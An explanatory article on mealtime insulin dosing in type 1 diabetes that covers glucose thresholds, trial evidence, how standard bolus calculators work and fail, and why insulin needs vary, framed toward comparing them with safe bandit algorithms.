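# Safe bandit algorithms for mealtime insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes, compared with standard dose calculators

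## What must a mealtime insulin dose achieve, and which glucose levels are unsafe?

Type 1 diabetes is a chronic disease in which the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's tissues and restrains the liver from releasing more. People with the disease must take insulin for life, and they or a caregiver must choose a dose at every meal. Too small a dose leaves glucose high for hours, while too large a dose can lower it enough to cause confusion, seizures or, rarely, death. Many people work out the dose with a standard calculator, which applies a fixed formula and personal settings that change only when someone edits them. Safe bandit algorithms, a newer approach, adjust their advice from meal to meal based on the glucose levels that followed earlier doses, and recommend only doses that appear safe from the data so far.

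### Insulin treatment and who chooses the dose

Treatment imitates the pancreas with basal and bolus insulin. Basal insulin covers the body's needs between meals and overnight. Bolus insulin is a fast-acting dose taken for a meal or to correct high glucose. With multiple daily injections, a person takes long-acting insulin once or twice a day and fast-acting insulin before meals. A pump uses only fast-acting insulin, which it infuses under the skin slowly all day as the basal supply and in larger amounts at mealtimes. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes. In automated insulin delivery, an algorithm adjusts the pump's insulin flow in response to CGM readings.

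Automated insulin delivery has not eliminated mealtime decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of dosing software, Tyler and Jacobs (2020) note that many people decline automated systems because of cost, inconvenience or the form of the device, and that injections remain the main treatment for many people worldwide. Most automated systems in use still require the wearer to enter each meal, because a sensor detects food only after glucose starts to rise, and insulin given then is late. In the survey reported in *Severe hypoglycemia and impaired awareness of hypoglycemia persist* (2024), 91.7% of 2,074 American adults used a continuous glucose monitor, but only about half used automated delivery. The respondents came from a diabetes registry and its online community, so they were probably better equipped than average.

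To choose a dose, a person must weigh their current glucose level and its direction, the carbohydrate in the meal, how strongly insulin works in their body, how much insulin is still acting from earlier doses (the insulin on board), and any exercise or illness. They must also plan meals, count carbohydrates and check their glucose, work that *Artificial Intelligence for Diabetes Management and Decision Support* (Contreras and Vehi, 2018) describes as often very burdensome. Tyler and Jacobs put the wait for a professional to adjust the dose settings at 12 to 24 weeks, during which a person eats several hundred meals.

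### One meal over five hours

Suppose that at noon someone with a glucose level of 120 mg/dL injects six units of fast-acting insulin and eats a lunch containing 60 grams of carbohydrate. (These numbers are illustrative; doses differ widely between people.) Glucose from the carbohydrate starts to reach the blood within about 15 minutes. The insulin has to be absorbed into the bloodstream from under the skin. Modern fast-acting types begin to lower glucose after about 10 to 20 minutes, act most strongly between about one and two hours, and fade over three to five hours. During the first hour, glucose therefore enters the blood faster than the insulin can clear it, and the level rises, perhaps to 170 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee (2024), in *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*, places the usual peak one to two hours after the start of a meal. For many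 adults, it recommends a peak below 180 mg/dL and a level of 80 to 130 mg/dL before eating.

Glucose starts to fall at about two o'clock. By three, the gut has absorbed most of the lunch but some of the insulin is still active, so an overdose shows in these later hours. By four or five, the insulin has little effect left, and glucose is back near 120 mg/dL if the dose matched the meal. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, a dose one unit too large leaves it near 80, which is harmless. Unless the person eats something first, a dose two units too large would bring it down to about 40, which is a medical emergency. With two units too few, glucose would end near 200, which is too high but not dangerous that afternoon.

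A healthy pancreas stops releasing insulin as glucose drops, but a person cannot remove insulin they have already injected. A pump can pause its basal flow but cannot take back a bolus. The way to counter an excessive dose is therefore to add glucose. The committee advises a conscious person below 70 mg/dL to take glucose, preferably in pure form, and to repeat it after fifteen minutes if the level is still low. This works only if the person notices the fall and can still swallow. The committee also recommends that everyone on insulin have a prescription for glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose, which another person can give in an emergency. A dose that was too small is easier to correct, because the person can inject more later, as long as they account for the insulin still on board.

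### The thresholds and the targets

Four glucose levels divide the scale into zones. The table lists these levels and the share of time most adults should spend in each zone, as measured by a CGM worn for about two weeks.

| Glucose level | Name | Target share of time | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L) | Level 2 hypoglycaemia | Under 1% | Under about 15 minutes |
| Below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) | Hypoglycaemia (time below range) | Under 4% | Under about an hour |
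| 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L) | Time in range | Over 70% | Over about 17 hours |
| Above 180 mg/dL (10.0 mmol/L) | Hyperglycaemia | Under 25% | Under 6 hours |
| Above 250 mg/dL (13.9 mmol/L) | Level 2 hyperglycaemia | Under 5% | Under about 70 minutes |

The lower thresholds have a physiological basis. At around 70 mg/dL, people without diabetes begin to release adrenaline and related hormones to counter the fall. The signs of this response are shakiness, sweating and hunger. Below 54 mg/dL, the brain starts to run short of glucose, and the committee calls for immediate action. Severe hypoglycaemia, or level 3, is an episode in which a person's mental or physical state is so altered that they need someone else's help to recover, whatever the glucose reading. Someone therefore has to report severe episodes, because a sensor can measure only time below range.

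The targets come from a 2019 international consensus, whose figures *Time in range* sets out. *Diabetes technology (Update 2026)* (2026), a German-language overview, still gives the goal of more than 70% of time in range for most people. For older or frail adults, the consensus lowers that goal to 50% and tightens the limit on time below 70 mg/dL to 1%, accepting some high glucose to reduce lows. Tyler and Jacobs would consider it impressive if decision software raised time in range from 50% to 60% without affecting hypoglycaemia. They credit two commercial automated delivery systems with gains of 5 and 10 percentage points.

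Shares of time have a weakness. An hour at 68 mg/dL and an hour at 45 add the same amount to time below range, though the second is far more dangerous. The low and high blood glucose indices (LBGI and HBGI), which Boris Kovatchev and colleagues devised, weight each reading by how far it strays. For a glucose reading g in mg/dL, the calculation first rescales it:

f(g) = 1.509 × [(ln g)^1.084 − 5.381]

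f(g) is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL, negative below and positive above. The risk score of a reading is 10 × f(g)². LBGI is the average of these scores over all readings, with readings above 112.5 counted as zero. HBGI is the same average with readings below 112.5 counted as zero. Readings of 70 and 180 both score a little under 8, and readings of 50 and 250 both score about 22, so a drop from 70 to 50 adds as much to the score as a rise from 180 to 250. Kovatchev and colleagues chose the constants so that the two ends of the target range would score the same. The equivalence is therefore a convention and does not measure how much harm a person suffers at 50 or at 250.

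### Why the two errors are unequal

An overdose at lunch can cause a fall or a car crash the same afternoon. An underdose may cause thirst and tiredness, but most of the harm comes from repeated underdosing, as years of high glucose injure the nerves and the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys. A near-total lack of insulin can lead within a day or so to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, but a meal dose that is a unit or two short does not ordinarily cause it while basal insulin is working.

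Investigators in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) enrolled 1,441 people aged 13 to 39 at 29 centres in the United States and Canada between 1983 and 1989, and followed them for 6.5 years on average. They randomly assigned participants to conventional treatment, with one or two injections a day, or to intensive treatment, with a pump or at least three injections a day, frequent glucose tests and the aim of near-normal glucose. Haemoglobin A1c, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over two to three months, was about 7% in the intensive group and 9% in the conventional group.

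*The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993) reported that intensive treatment cut the risk of retinopathy, damage to the retina, by 76% among people who had none at the start, and slowed its progression by 54% in those who already had a mild form. Intensive treatment also reduced albuminuria, a leak of protein into the urine that signals kidney damage, by 54%, and clinical nerve damage by 60%. *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* reports that longer follow-up showed a 57% lower risk of non-fatal heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular disease.

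Intensive treatment increased the risk of severe hypoglycaemia. The DCCT Research Group (1995), in *Adverse Events and Their Association With Treatment Regimens*, counted 61.2 severe episodes per 100 patient-years under intensive treatment against 18.7 under conventional treatment, or roughly three episodes per person every five years instead of one. Rates of episodes with coma or seizure were 16.3 and 5.4 per 100 patient-years. About a third of the intensive group never had a severe episode, while 14% had ten or more. Lasting injury was rare, and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups (seven and four). However, an independent committee judged hypoglycaemia the principal cause of ten major accidents, and one of the car crashes it caused killed a passenger. The rate of severe episodes barely fell over the years, even as patients gained experience with the regimen. The trial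 excluded people with a history of repeated hypoglycaemic coma or seizure, and the researchers warned that rates elsewhere might differ.

The DCCT compared whole regimens rather than individual meal doses, and it predates CGMs and today's fast-acting insulins, so its figures can't be used to estimate the harm from one extra unit at lunch. They are still relevant to how a dosing method should weigh overdosing against underdosing. The relation between average glucose and complications is curved, so most of the benefit comes from bringing very high levels down to moderate ones. The committee notes that lowering A1c from 7% to 6% brings a much smaller absolute gain. For someone already near target, slightly lower glucose after lunch brings little benefit, and a single serious low can outweigh it. This is a reason to set a limit on hypoglycaemia and reduce high glucose only within that limit.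 Long-term underdosing would still be harmful, since years of higher glucose led to more complications in the DCCT's conventional-treatment group.

Later follow-up of the same people suggests that the glucose level itself helps drive the risk. Gubitosi-Klug, Braffett and colleagues (2017), in *Risk of Severe Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes Over 30 Years*, found that the two groups' rates of severe hypoglycaemia converged after the trial as their A1c levels became similar. The rates, as corrected in an *Erratum* (2021), were 40.8 per 100 patient-years in the former intensive group and 36.6 in the former conventional group. Half of all participants had at least one severe episode over the three decades, and a previous episode was the strongest predictor of another.

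Newer technology has not made such episodes rare. About 20% of respondents in the American survey had had at least one severe episode in the previous 12 months, whether or not they used a CGM or automated delivery. medwireNews' *Type 1 diabetes hypoglycemia burden persists despite technology use* reports that these answers were collected in spring 2021 and that the problem persisted in a second round in 2023. *A cross-sectional questionnaire study* (Baxter, Baillie and colleagues, 2024) found that 16.0% of 189 adults at an Edinburgh clinic reported a severe episode, and that 17.5% had impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia, meaning that the usual warning symptoms are weak or absent. Impaired awareness raises the risk of a severe episode six-fold, according to *The impact of technology on impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia* (Berry, Goodman and colleagues, 2025). People with impaired awareness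 are the least able to rely on eating something in time.

This kind of survey cannot show that the devices fail to help, because people who have had bad episodes may be the first to get them. Trials of the devices provide better evidence. Tyler and Jacobs cite figures in which time in hypoglycaemia fell from 6.4% to 3.4% with one automated system and from 3.6% to 1.6% with the other, while time in range rose. Tighter control therefore need not increase hypoglycaemia, although it did in the DCCT. These results do not establish whether better mealtime doses alone can achieve the same. That would be harder for people on injections, who have no pump to cut basal insulin when a bolus is too large.

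### Dosing as a contextual bandit

One way to improve doses from experience is to treat each meal as a round of a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts learns about each machine only by playing it. In the contextual version, the player also gets some information about the situation before each choice. At a meal, the context is the food and the current glucose level, the action is the insulin dose, and the result is the glucose level some hours later. An algorithm uses past meals to estimate which dose suits the context, recommends that dose, and updates its estimates after seeing the result. The record never includes the glucose level that a different dose would have produced at the same meal. To find out whether seven units would have worked better than six, the algorithm has to recommend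 seven at a similar meal later, and if seven is too many, the person's glucose will fall too low.

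## How does a standard dose calculator work, and how good is it?

A standard calculator, with its fixed formula, never runs that kind of experiment. Pump makers introduced such calculators in the early 2000s, and people on injections can now find them in some glucose meters and in phone apps. Nearly all use a version of one formula:

dose = carbohydrate / CR + (current glucose − target) / CF − IOB

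The carbohydrate ratio (CR) is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, so carbohydrate / CR is the insulin for the food. The correction factor (CF) is the expected fall in glucose, in mg/dL, from one unit. The formula divides the difference between current and target glucose by CF to get the correction dose, which is negative if glucose is below target and so reduces the total. It then subtracts insulin on board (IOB), the insulin from earlier doses that is still active. Otherwise, someone who corrects the same high reading twice within two hours could take twice the insulin needed.

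Suppose someone with a glucose level of 160 mg/dL and a target of 110 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, with a CR of 10, a CF of 50 and one unit on board. (The numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not dosing advice.) Covering the food takes 60/10 = 6 units, the correction adds 50/50 = 1, and the insulin on board subtracts 1, so the calculator recommends 6 units. If one unit actually covers 12 grams in this person, the food takes only 5 units, and the right total dose is also 5. The extra unit lowers glucose to about 60, 50 mg/dL below the target, which is hypoglycaemia.

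The dosing error grows with the size of the meal. With the same wrong ratio, the calculator gives half a unit too much for a 30-gram snack, which leaves glucose near 85, and one and a half units too much for a 90-gram dinner, which leaves it near 35. An error in CF has no effect when glucose is at target and a larger effect the further glucose is from target. Comparing large meals with small ones, and high starting levels with normal ones, therefore helps to show which setting is wrong.

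Many devices put limits around the formula. *AIDCare* describes a prototype that estimates carbohydrate from images of food. The prototype keeps each dose between zero and a set maximum, and lets only clinicians change CR and CF. A maximum can stop someone who enters 600 grams instead of 60 from getting a 60-unit dose, but it would still allow the 6-unit dose in the example. The limits on the settings themselves are loose. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a pump that accepts any CR from 1 to 150 grams and any CF from 1 to 400 mg/dL.

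### Setting and adjusting the two ratios

No blood test measures CR or CF, so clinicians usually start from the total daily dose, which is all the basal and bolus insulin a person takes in a day. Someone who needs a lot of insulin tends to get less effect from each unit. *Carbohydrate Counting in Children and Adolescents with Type 1 Diabetes* (Tascini, Berioli and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual rules: divide 500 by the daily dose to get CR, and divide 1800 by it to get CF, or 1500 for the older, slower regular insulin. For very young children who need less than 10 units a day, the paper replaces the 500 with 300 to 450. A workbook for pump users from NHS Forth Valley (2021), a Scottish health board, divides 130 by the daily dose to get CF in mmol/L, equivalent to about 2340 in mg/dL. For a person on 40 units a day, the choice of rule changes the dose by up to about half a unit.

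| Rule | Setting at 40 units a day | Resulting dose |
|---|---|---|
| 500 / daily dose | CR 12.5 g | 4.8 units for 60 g of carbohydrate |
| 450 / daily dose | CR 11.3 g | 5.3 units for 60 g of carbohydrate |
| 1800 / daily dose | CF 45 mg/dL | 2.2 units for 100 mg/dL above target |
| 130 / daily dose (in mmol/L) | CF 59 mg/dL | 1.7 units for 100 mg/dL above target |

These rules remain in use. *Comparison of Optimised MDI versus Pumps with or without Sensors*, the protocol of a trial in people prone to severe hypoglycaemia, used the 500 rule for every participant. *Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* describes an app for patients in Iraq that calculates both settings from the daily dose. However, the rules provide only starting points. Tascini and colleagues cite a study in which meal doses were larger than the 500 rule gives, particularly at breakfast and in children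 before puberty, and correction doses were slightly smaller than the CF rule gives.

John Walsh, a diabetes educator in California, tried to base the formulas on pump records. For the *Actual Pump Practices Study*, he and his colleagues analysed data from 396 pumps that received glucose readings directly from a meter. They took the third with the lowest average glucose and derived formulas for CR, CF and basal rates from their settings. Average glucose was 144 mg/dL in that third and 227 in the highest third. The lowest third had an average CR of 10.8 grams and used an average of 47.9 units a day. The product of these two numbers is 517, close to the 500 rule. For the middle third, the product is about 600, which is a weaker setting. The method assumes that people with the lowest glucose have the best settings. But they also checked their glucose more often than the highest third (4.7 times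 a day against 4.0), and a low average can hide frequent lows.

Any rule that calculates settings from the daily dose is partly circular, because an error in that dose carries over into the settings. Someone who takes 40 units a day but needs 50 gets a CR of 12.5 from the 500 rule instead of 10, so the calculator keeps underdosing them. Walsh's 2011 guidelines for adults address this by correcting the daily dose based on average glucose before calculating the settings.

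The settings are then adjusted by trial and error. The basal dose is adjusted first, because if it is wrong, glucose drifts even without food and the person may blame the meal dose. To test CR, the person eats a carefully counted meal when glucose is near target and little insulin is still active, then checks where glucose settles some hours later. If it repeatedly ends low, CR should go up. *Check Your CarbF ICR*, a guide for pump users, recommends steps of 1 gram for ratios between 10 and 15, but only 0.3 to 0.5 grams for ratios between 5 and 10. At 1 gram per step, the person in the example needs about two rounds of testing to get from 10 to 12. To test CF, NHS Forth Valley suggests taking one unit when glucose is above target but fairly stable and no insulin is active, then seeing how far glucose falls.

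A CR tuned in this way also compensates for the person's habitual errors in counting carbohydrate. Someone who always counts 50 grams when the plate holds 60 will end up with a ratio that makes up for the missing 10. That ratio will give the wrong dose when the count is accurate, whether the count comes from another person or from software that estimates carbohydrate from a photograph.

### Results against manual calculation

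Dose calculators have improved glucose control only slightly in trials, even though working out a dose by hand is error-prone. Montanari, Gabbay and Dib (2022), in *Comparison of three insulin bolus calculators to increase time in range*, cite a study in which manual calculation produced roughly ten times as many errors as an automated calculator.

Proponents most often cite the ABACUS trial. *Automated bolus advisor control and usability study (ABACUS)* (Cavan, Ziegler and colleagues, 2012) describes its design. Participants were randomly assigned to use either a glucose meter with a built-in calculator or an ordinary meter and manual calculation for six months. All were on multiple daily injections, had high A1c and had to show that they could count carbohydrate. Clinicians regularly reviewed the settings in both groups. Roche, which makes the meter, employed some of the authors. The trial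 enrolled 218 people in Britain and Germany, 202 with type 1 diabetes, and their average A1c was 8.9%. Among the 193 who finished, 56.0% of the calculator group lowered their A1c by more than 0.5 percentage points, compared with 34.4% of the manual group. Readings below 50 mg/dL made up less than 2% of the total in both groups, and severe hypoglycaemia did not increase.

Some of the calculator's benefit may have come from better insulin settings rather than correct arithmetic. A follow-up analysis by Cavan, Ziegler and colleagues, *Use of an insulin bolus advisor facilitates earlier and more frequent changes*, found that people with the calculator had their insulin settings changed earlier and more often than those without. Perhaps the meter's stored records made problems easier to spot.

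Pooled results are less impressive. In *The effect of bolus advisors on glycaemic parameters in adults with diabetes*, den Brok, Svensson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 randomised trials with 1,645 adults, 92% of whom had type 1 diabetes. In the ten trials with usable data, calculators lowered A1c by 0.11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), less than clinicians usually consider meaningful. The two groups in the DCCT differed by about 2 points. Five of the 18 trials tested adaptive calculators, but the result is similar without them. Among parallel-group trials of standard calculators without a high risk of bias, the reduction was 0.19 points. LBGI was slightly lower with a calculator in the five trials that reported it. The number of hypoglycaemic events, time in range and time below range did not differ significantly. Few trials reported hypoglycaemia in comparable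 ways, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Den Brok and colleagues offer several explanations. The formula can be no more accurate than the carbohydrate count and settings entered into it, and it leaves out exercise, illness, sleep, fat and protein. A calculator also does not adjust basal insulin. Participants started with a median A1c of 8.45%, and at that level high fasting glucose accounts for much of the excess. Even much better mealtime doses, including those chosen by a learning algorithm, would therefore lower A1c only a little.

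People also have to keep using the calculator. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Different Dietary Educational Approaches for Carbohydrate Counting* reports the DIET-CARB trial, in which one group learned advanced carbohydrate counting and received a calculator app. After six months, the group's change in A1c differed from the change under standard care by only 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. During the programme, 60% of the group used the app several times a day, but 36% had stopped using it by the later follow-up.

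Montanari and colleagues found much larger gains in a Brazilian trial of adults with A1c of at least 8.5% who attended a public clinic. They randomly assigned 168 people on injections to a meter with a calculator or to a phone app. After six months, the share of readings in range had risen from 29% to 38% with the meter and from 28% to 36% with the app. A1c had fallen by 1.08 points with the meter and 0.64 with the app, and the frequency of readings below 70 mg/dL did not change significantly. But neither group calculated doses by hand. The comparison group was 35 people who already used pumps and were not randomly assigned, and their time in range stayed near 40%. All participants received refresher education and new CR and CF settings, which an investigator calculated with the 450 and 1800 rules. More than half of the people assigned to injections with a calculator dropped out, and Den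 Brok and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. The trial shows that poorly controlled patients who stay in such a programme can improve a good deal, but not how much of the improvement came from the calculator rather than the new settings and training.

### Adding the glucose trend

Someone at 160 mg/dL needs less insulin if their glucose is falling fast than if it is rising, but the basic formula ignores this. The Omnipod 5 pump's calculator can take both the glucose level and its trend from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM). It raises the usual dose by up to 30% if glucose is rising and cuts it by up to 100% if glucose is falling. *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* (Pinsker, Church and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone at 180 mg/dL and rising, whose dose increases from the standard 4 units to 4.8.

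One study tested a dose calculator that uses the glucose trend in 25 people aged 6 to 70, with their pump's automatic insulin adjustment switched off. Each person spent a week entering fingerstick readings into the standard calculator, then a week using the trend-based one. In the four hours after a bolus, time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, or by about a minute and a half per bolus. Time above 180 mg/dL rose from 32.1% to 34.0%, which could be due to chance. Over the full 24 hours, time below range hardly changed (2.9% and 2.7%). Everyone used the standard calculator first, so the order of the weeks could explain part of the difference, as could the switch from fingersticks to sensor readings. Several authors worked for Insulet, the pump's maker. The results are mildly encouraging on safety but far too limited to show whether using the trend improves doses overall.

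### An app in everyday use

In *Clinical performance of Hedia Diabetes Assistant bolus calculator for diabetes management*, Pedersen, Østerskov and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 1,342 adults who had begun using a commercial dosing app, rather than recruiting people who agree to visits and training, as trials do. Some of the researchers work for Hedia, the app's maker. Over 12 weeks, the average low blood glucose index (LBGI) fell by 17%, from 0.73 to 0.61, while the high blood glucose index (HBGI) and estimated A1c did not change significantly. An LBGI below 2.5 counts as low risk, so most users had little hypoglycaemia to prevent.

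In contrast, the 335 users who began with an estimated A1c of 8% or more saw it fall by 1.1 points, but their LBGI rose by 31%. A calculator that gets people to take insulin they had been missing will tend to have both effects. Chance may also have contributed, since people selected for an unusually high first week tend to have more ordinary weeks later. The study had no control group to separate these explanations, and by week 12 only 41% of users were still supplying glucose data.

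### How calculators go wrong

Wrong settings are probably the most common fault and the hardest to see, because the calculator displays a dose in the same way whether its settings are right or wrong. Walsh, Wroblewski and Bailey, in *Insulin Pump Settings*, examined average carbohydrate ratios from 468 pumps and correction factors from 452. The values fell into clusters with gaps between them, as one would expect if wearers and clinicians had settled on convenient numbers. Values tuned to each person's body should have spread out fairly smoothly. Settings also become outdated as a person's needs change, for reasons the next section covers. Waits for a professional adjustment are long, so a ratio that was once right may go on producing poor doses for months.

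Miscounting carbohydrate has the same effect as using a wrong ratio. Counting 60 grams for a 50-gram meal at a CR of 10 adds one unit, just as the wrong CR did in the example. Tascini and colleagues report that errors of 10 grams made no difference to blood glucose in studies, whereas errors of 20 grams in a 60-gram meal could cause highs or lows. The first finding is hard to reconcile with the formula, which predicts that the extra unit will lower glucose by 50 mg/dL when CF is 50. Ordinary variation after meals may hide a drop of that size in a small group, or the response may be less regular than the formula implies. It would be unwise to assume the error is harmless for someone whose glucose starts close to the lower limit.

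Two calculators with identical CR, CF and target can recommend different doses because manufacturers handle insulin on board differently. The formula above subtracts all of it from the whole dose. Diabetes Australia's *insulin bolus calculators* describes subtracting it from the correction only, and the Hedia app does the same. In the Omnipod 5, insulin from an earlier meal reduces only the new correction, while insulin from an earlier correction can also reduce the new meal dose. The reasoning is that insulin from an earlier meal is still needed to cover that meal. For the same 60-gram meal, but with two units on board, the simple formula gives 5 units. The Omnipod rule also gives 5 if those two units came from a correction, but 6 if they came from a meal.

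The assumed duration of insulin action matters even more. A comparison table from the British Dietetic Association (BDA) includes some apps that let users edit the duration and others that fix it by insulin type. The association tested the calculators with a meal of 40 grams of carbohydrate at a glucose of 14.7 mmol/L (265 mg/dL), then with the same glucose reading two hours later and no food. With its settings (CR 10, CF 2 mmol/L, target about 5.5), the formula gives 8.6 units at the start. If insulin on board declines in a straight line, a three-hour duration leaves 2.9 units after two hours, and the calculator recommends another 1.7. A five-hour duration leaves 5.2 units, more than the 4.6-unit correction, so the calculator recommends nothing. A person who switches device and copies over CR and CF may therefore get quite different advice if the new device uses a different duration.

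Some apps do not apply the formula reliably. Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, tested all 46 English-language calculators that they could find and run from the British Apple and Android stores in 2013. In 67%, the user risked getting an inappropriate dose even after entering everything correctly. Only one app was free of problems. In 37%, the displayed dose did not always update when the inputs changed, so a user could take the dose for a previous meal. More than half would calculate with values missing, and some treated a blank glucose field as a reading of zero. With the settings in the example, that mistake would subtract 2.2 units from the meal dose. In 76%, the user had to allow for insulin on board, and forgetting to do so leads to an overdose.

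According to the survey, companies had already withdrawn a few medical apps over clinically relevant errors, including a pharmaceutical company's insulin calculator. Paid apps were no safer than free ones. The survey is old, and its rates cannot be applied to current products, some of which are certified as medical devices. The Hedia app, for example, has a European CE mark as a class IIb device. Certification can catch a calculator that computes the formula wrongly, but it cannot determine the right CR for each user.

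### Tuned and untuned calculators

The "standard calculator" in a comparison can therefore have anything from carefully maintained settings to round numbers entered into a pump years ago. In the example, the calculator with a CR of 12 brings glucose to the target of 110, so no other method could do better at that meal. With a CR of 10, it brings glucose to 60, and almost any method that lowers the dose after a bad result will look like an improvement, even a nurse changing one setting by hand.

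The description of the comparator matters as much as the description of the algorithm. A reader needs to know who set CR and CF, how long ago, by what rule, and whether anyone could change them during the study. If clinicians retune every calculator at the start and then leave it alone, the comparator starts strong but may weaken over the months, which favours an algorithm that keeps adapting. Regular reviews, as in ABACUS, make the comparator harder to beat. Both comparisons are useful. Many people live with old settings, and an algorithm that only matched a good clinician's adjustments could still help them. But a trial against old settings could not show that the algorithm chose better doses than the clinician would have.

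## Why does the right dose differ between people and from meal to meal?

Even carefully maintained settings give the right dose only on average. Ruan, Thabit and colleagues, in *Variability of insulin requirements over 12-weeks of closed-loop insulin delivery in adults*, measured how much insulin 32 adults received from an automated system after trained educators had spent four to six weeks tuning each person's pump settings. The standard deviation of each person's daily total still averaged 17% of their mean, compared with 22% for daytime insulin and 31% for overnight insulin. Across the group, overnight insulin ranged from about half to three times the amount in the tuned settings.

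On a 6-unit dose, 22% is 1.3 units, but the comparison is rough. Participants entered their own meals, so part of the daytime variation comes from eating more on some days than others, which a standard calculator already accounts for. But a 16-hour total also smooths out differences between single meals.

How a learned recommender can handle a cause of variation depends on how long the cause lasts and whether it is recorded. The software can estimate a stable personal difference from repeated meals. It can adjust for a circumstance such as the time of day if it has that context before the dose. Unrecorded circumstances add noise, or unexplained scatter, to the glucose results. Slow changes in a person's insulin needs, called drift, make older results misleading.

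### Stable differences between people

Larger bodies generally need more insulin, but weight is a poor guide to an individual's dose. In a small trial reported in *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 18 people aged 14 to 70 used between 0.19 and 0.83 units per kilogram per day on their usual treatment. For a person weighing 70 kg, that is 13 to 58 units a day. Under the 500 rule, CR would be about 38 grams at the lowest daily dose and 9 at the highest, so a 60-gram meal would need 1.6 or 7 units. Some of the gap may reflect diet, since people who eat more carbohydrate use more insulin. Much of the rest comes from insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly the body responds to each unit. Abdominal fat lowers sensitivity, and regular exercise raises it.

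Growth and puberty greatly change the dose. In *Diurnal Variation of Real-Life Insulin Sensitivity Factor Among Children and Adolescents*, Hegab (2022) followed 93 Egyptian patients aged 6 to 18 for three months and adjusted their settings based on their glucose readings. The table gives the median CR in each group and the dose it implies for 60 grams of carbohydrate.

| Stage of puberty | Morning CR | Morning dose for 60 g | Evening CR | Evening dose for 60 g |
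|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puberty | 15 g | 4.0 units | 15 g | 4.0 units |
| Early to middle | 10 g | 6.0 units | 12 g | 5.0 units |
| Late or after | 6.25 g | 9.6 units | 7.5 g | 8.0 units |

Body size probably explains most of the gap between the groups, because daily insulin per kilogram was only about 7% higher in the last group than in the first. *The 2021–2022 position of Brazilian Diabetes Society on insulin therapy* gives puberty a larger role. It lists the usual need as 0.7 to 1.0 units per kilogram per day before puberty and in adulthood, and 1.0 to 2.0 during puberty, when growth hormone and other hormones oppose insulin. Fewer than a third of Hegab's patients had reached their glucose goals, so some of the adolescents may have needed more insulin than they were taking.

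Some people also still make a little insulin, especially in the first months after diagnosis. According to the Brazilian guideline, they need less than 0.5 units per kilogram per day during this remission. Their own insulin still rises and falls with glucose, so it makes dosing errors less harmful while it lasts.

If a person's glucose repeatedly ends too high after meals of different sizes, a learned recommender can raise the dose per gram of carbohydrate without identifying whether the cause is body fat, hormones or a poor initial guess.

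### Circumstances that can serve as context

Time of day is the easiest circumstance to use, because any phone records it. Across Hegab's patients, the median CR was 10 grams in the morning, 12 in the afternoon and 15 in the evening, so 60 grams of carbohydrate took 6 units of insulin at breakfast and 4 at dinner. The likely reason is growth hormone, which peaks during the night and makes the body resist insulin most strongly between about 8 and 10 in the morning. Standard calculators can already handle this pattern. *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (Vettoretti, Cappon and colleagues, 2020) reports that patients are often advised to use different settings at different hours.

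Fat and protein are harder to allow for. Fat slows stomach emptying and later makes the body less responsive to insulin, while the body turns some protein into glucose. *The Role of Dietary Protein and Fat in Glycaemic Control* reports that their effect can last 6 to 12 hours after a meal, well after a bolus has worn off. In the closed-loop studies it reviews, meals high in fat or protein needed 42% to 125% more insulin. For a meal that normally takes 6 units, that is an extra 2.5 to 7.5 units.

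Fat raises glucose even when eaten alone. *Does dietary fat cause a dose dependent glycemic response in youth* (2021) reports a rise of 0.28 mmol/L (5 mg/dL) for every 10 grams of fat in a drink, measured from five and a half hours after the drink. If the effect stays proportional, 60 grams of fat would add about 30 mg/dL. A recommender that checks glucose only three hours after eating would miss this later rise.

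Giving all the extra insulin at the start of the meal can cause a low before the fat takes effect. *Splitting Mealtime Insulin Doses for Mixed Fat and Protein Meals in Children* cites several studies in which extra insulin for fat and protein led to more hypoglycaemia, although in another study a 40% increase improved glucose without a significant rise in lows. Responses also vary widely between people. In an experiment described in *The Role of Protein and Fat Intake on Insulin Therapy*, 11 people aged 12 to 21 needed about 50% more insulin on average for a high-protein meal than for a low-protein meal with the same carbohydrate, but individual differences ranged from 1.3 units less to 9.4 units more. A fixed increase for protein would therefore be wrong for many people, whereas a recommender could learn each person's response if they recorded what they ate.

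Several other circumstances change the dose for hours or days:

- During exercise, muscles take up glucose with little help from insulin. They remain more sensitive to it for hours afterwards, so a normal dinner dose can cause a low overnight.
- Illness usually raises the need for insulin, because stress hormones make the liver release glucose and weaken insulin's effect.
- Many women need more insulin in the days before a period, when hormonal changes reduce their sensitivity to it.
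- Alcohol limits the liver's ability to make new glucose, which can cause a low many hours after drinking.

*Coming of age*, a 2016 review of automated insulin delivery, reports that a person's insulin need can range from a third to three times the planned amount even without illness, and that nobody knows exactly how much each cause contributes. Ruan and colleagues expected the menstrual cycle to make women's needs more variable, but they found slightly greater overnight variation in men, a difference that could have been due to chance.

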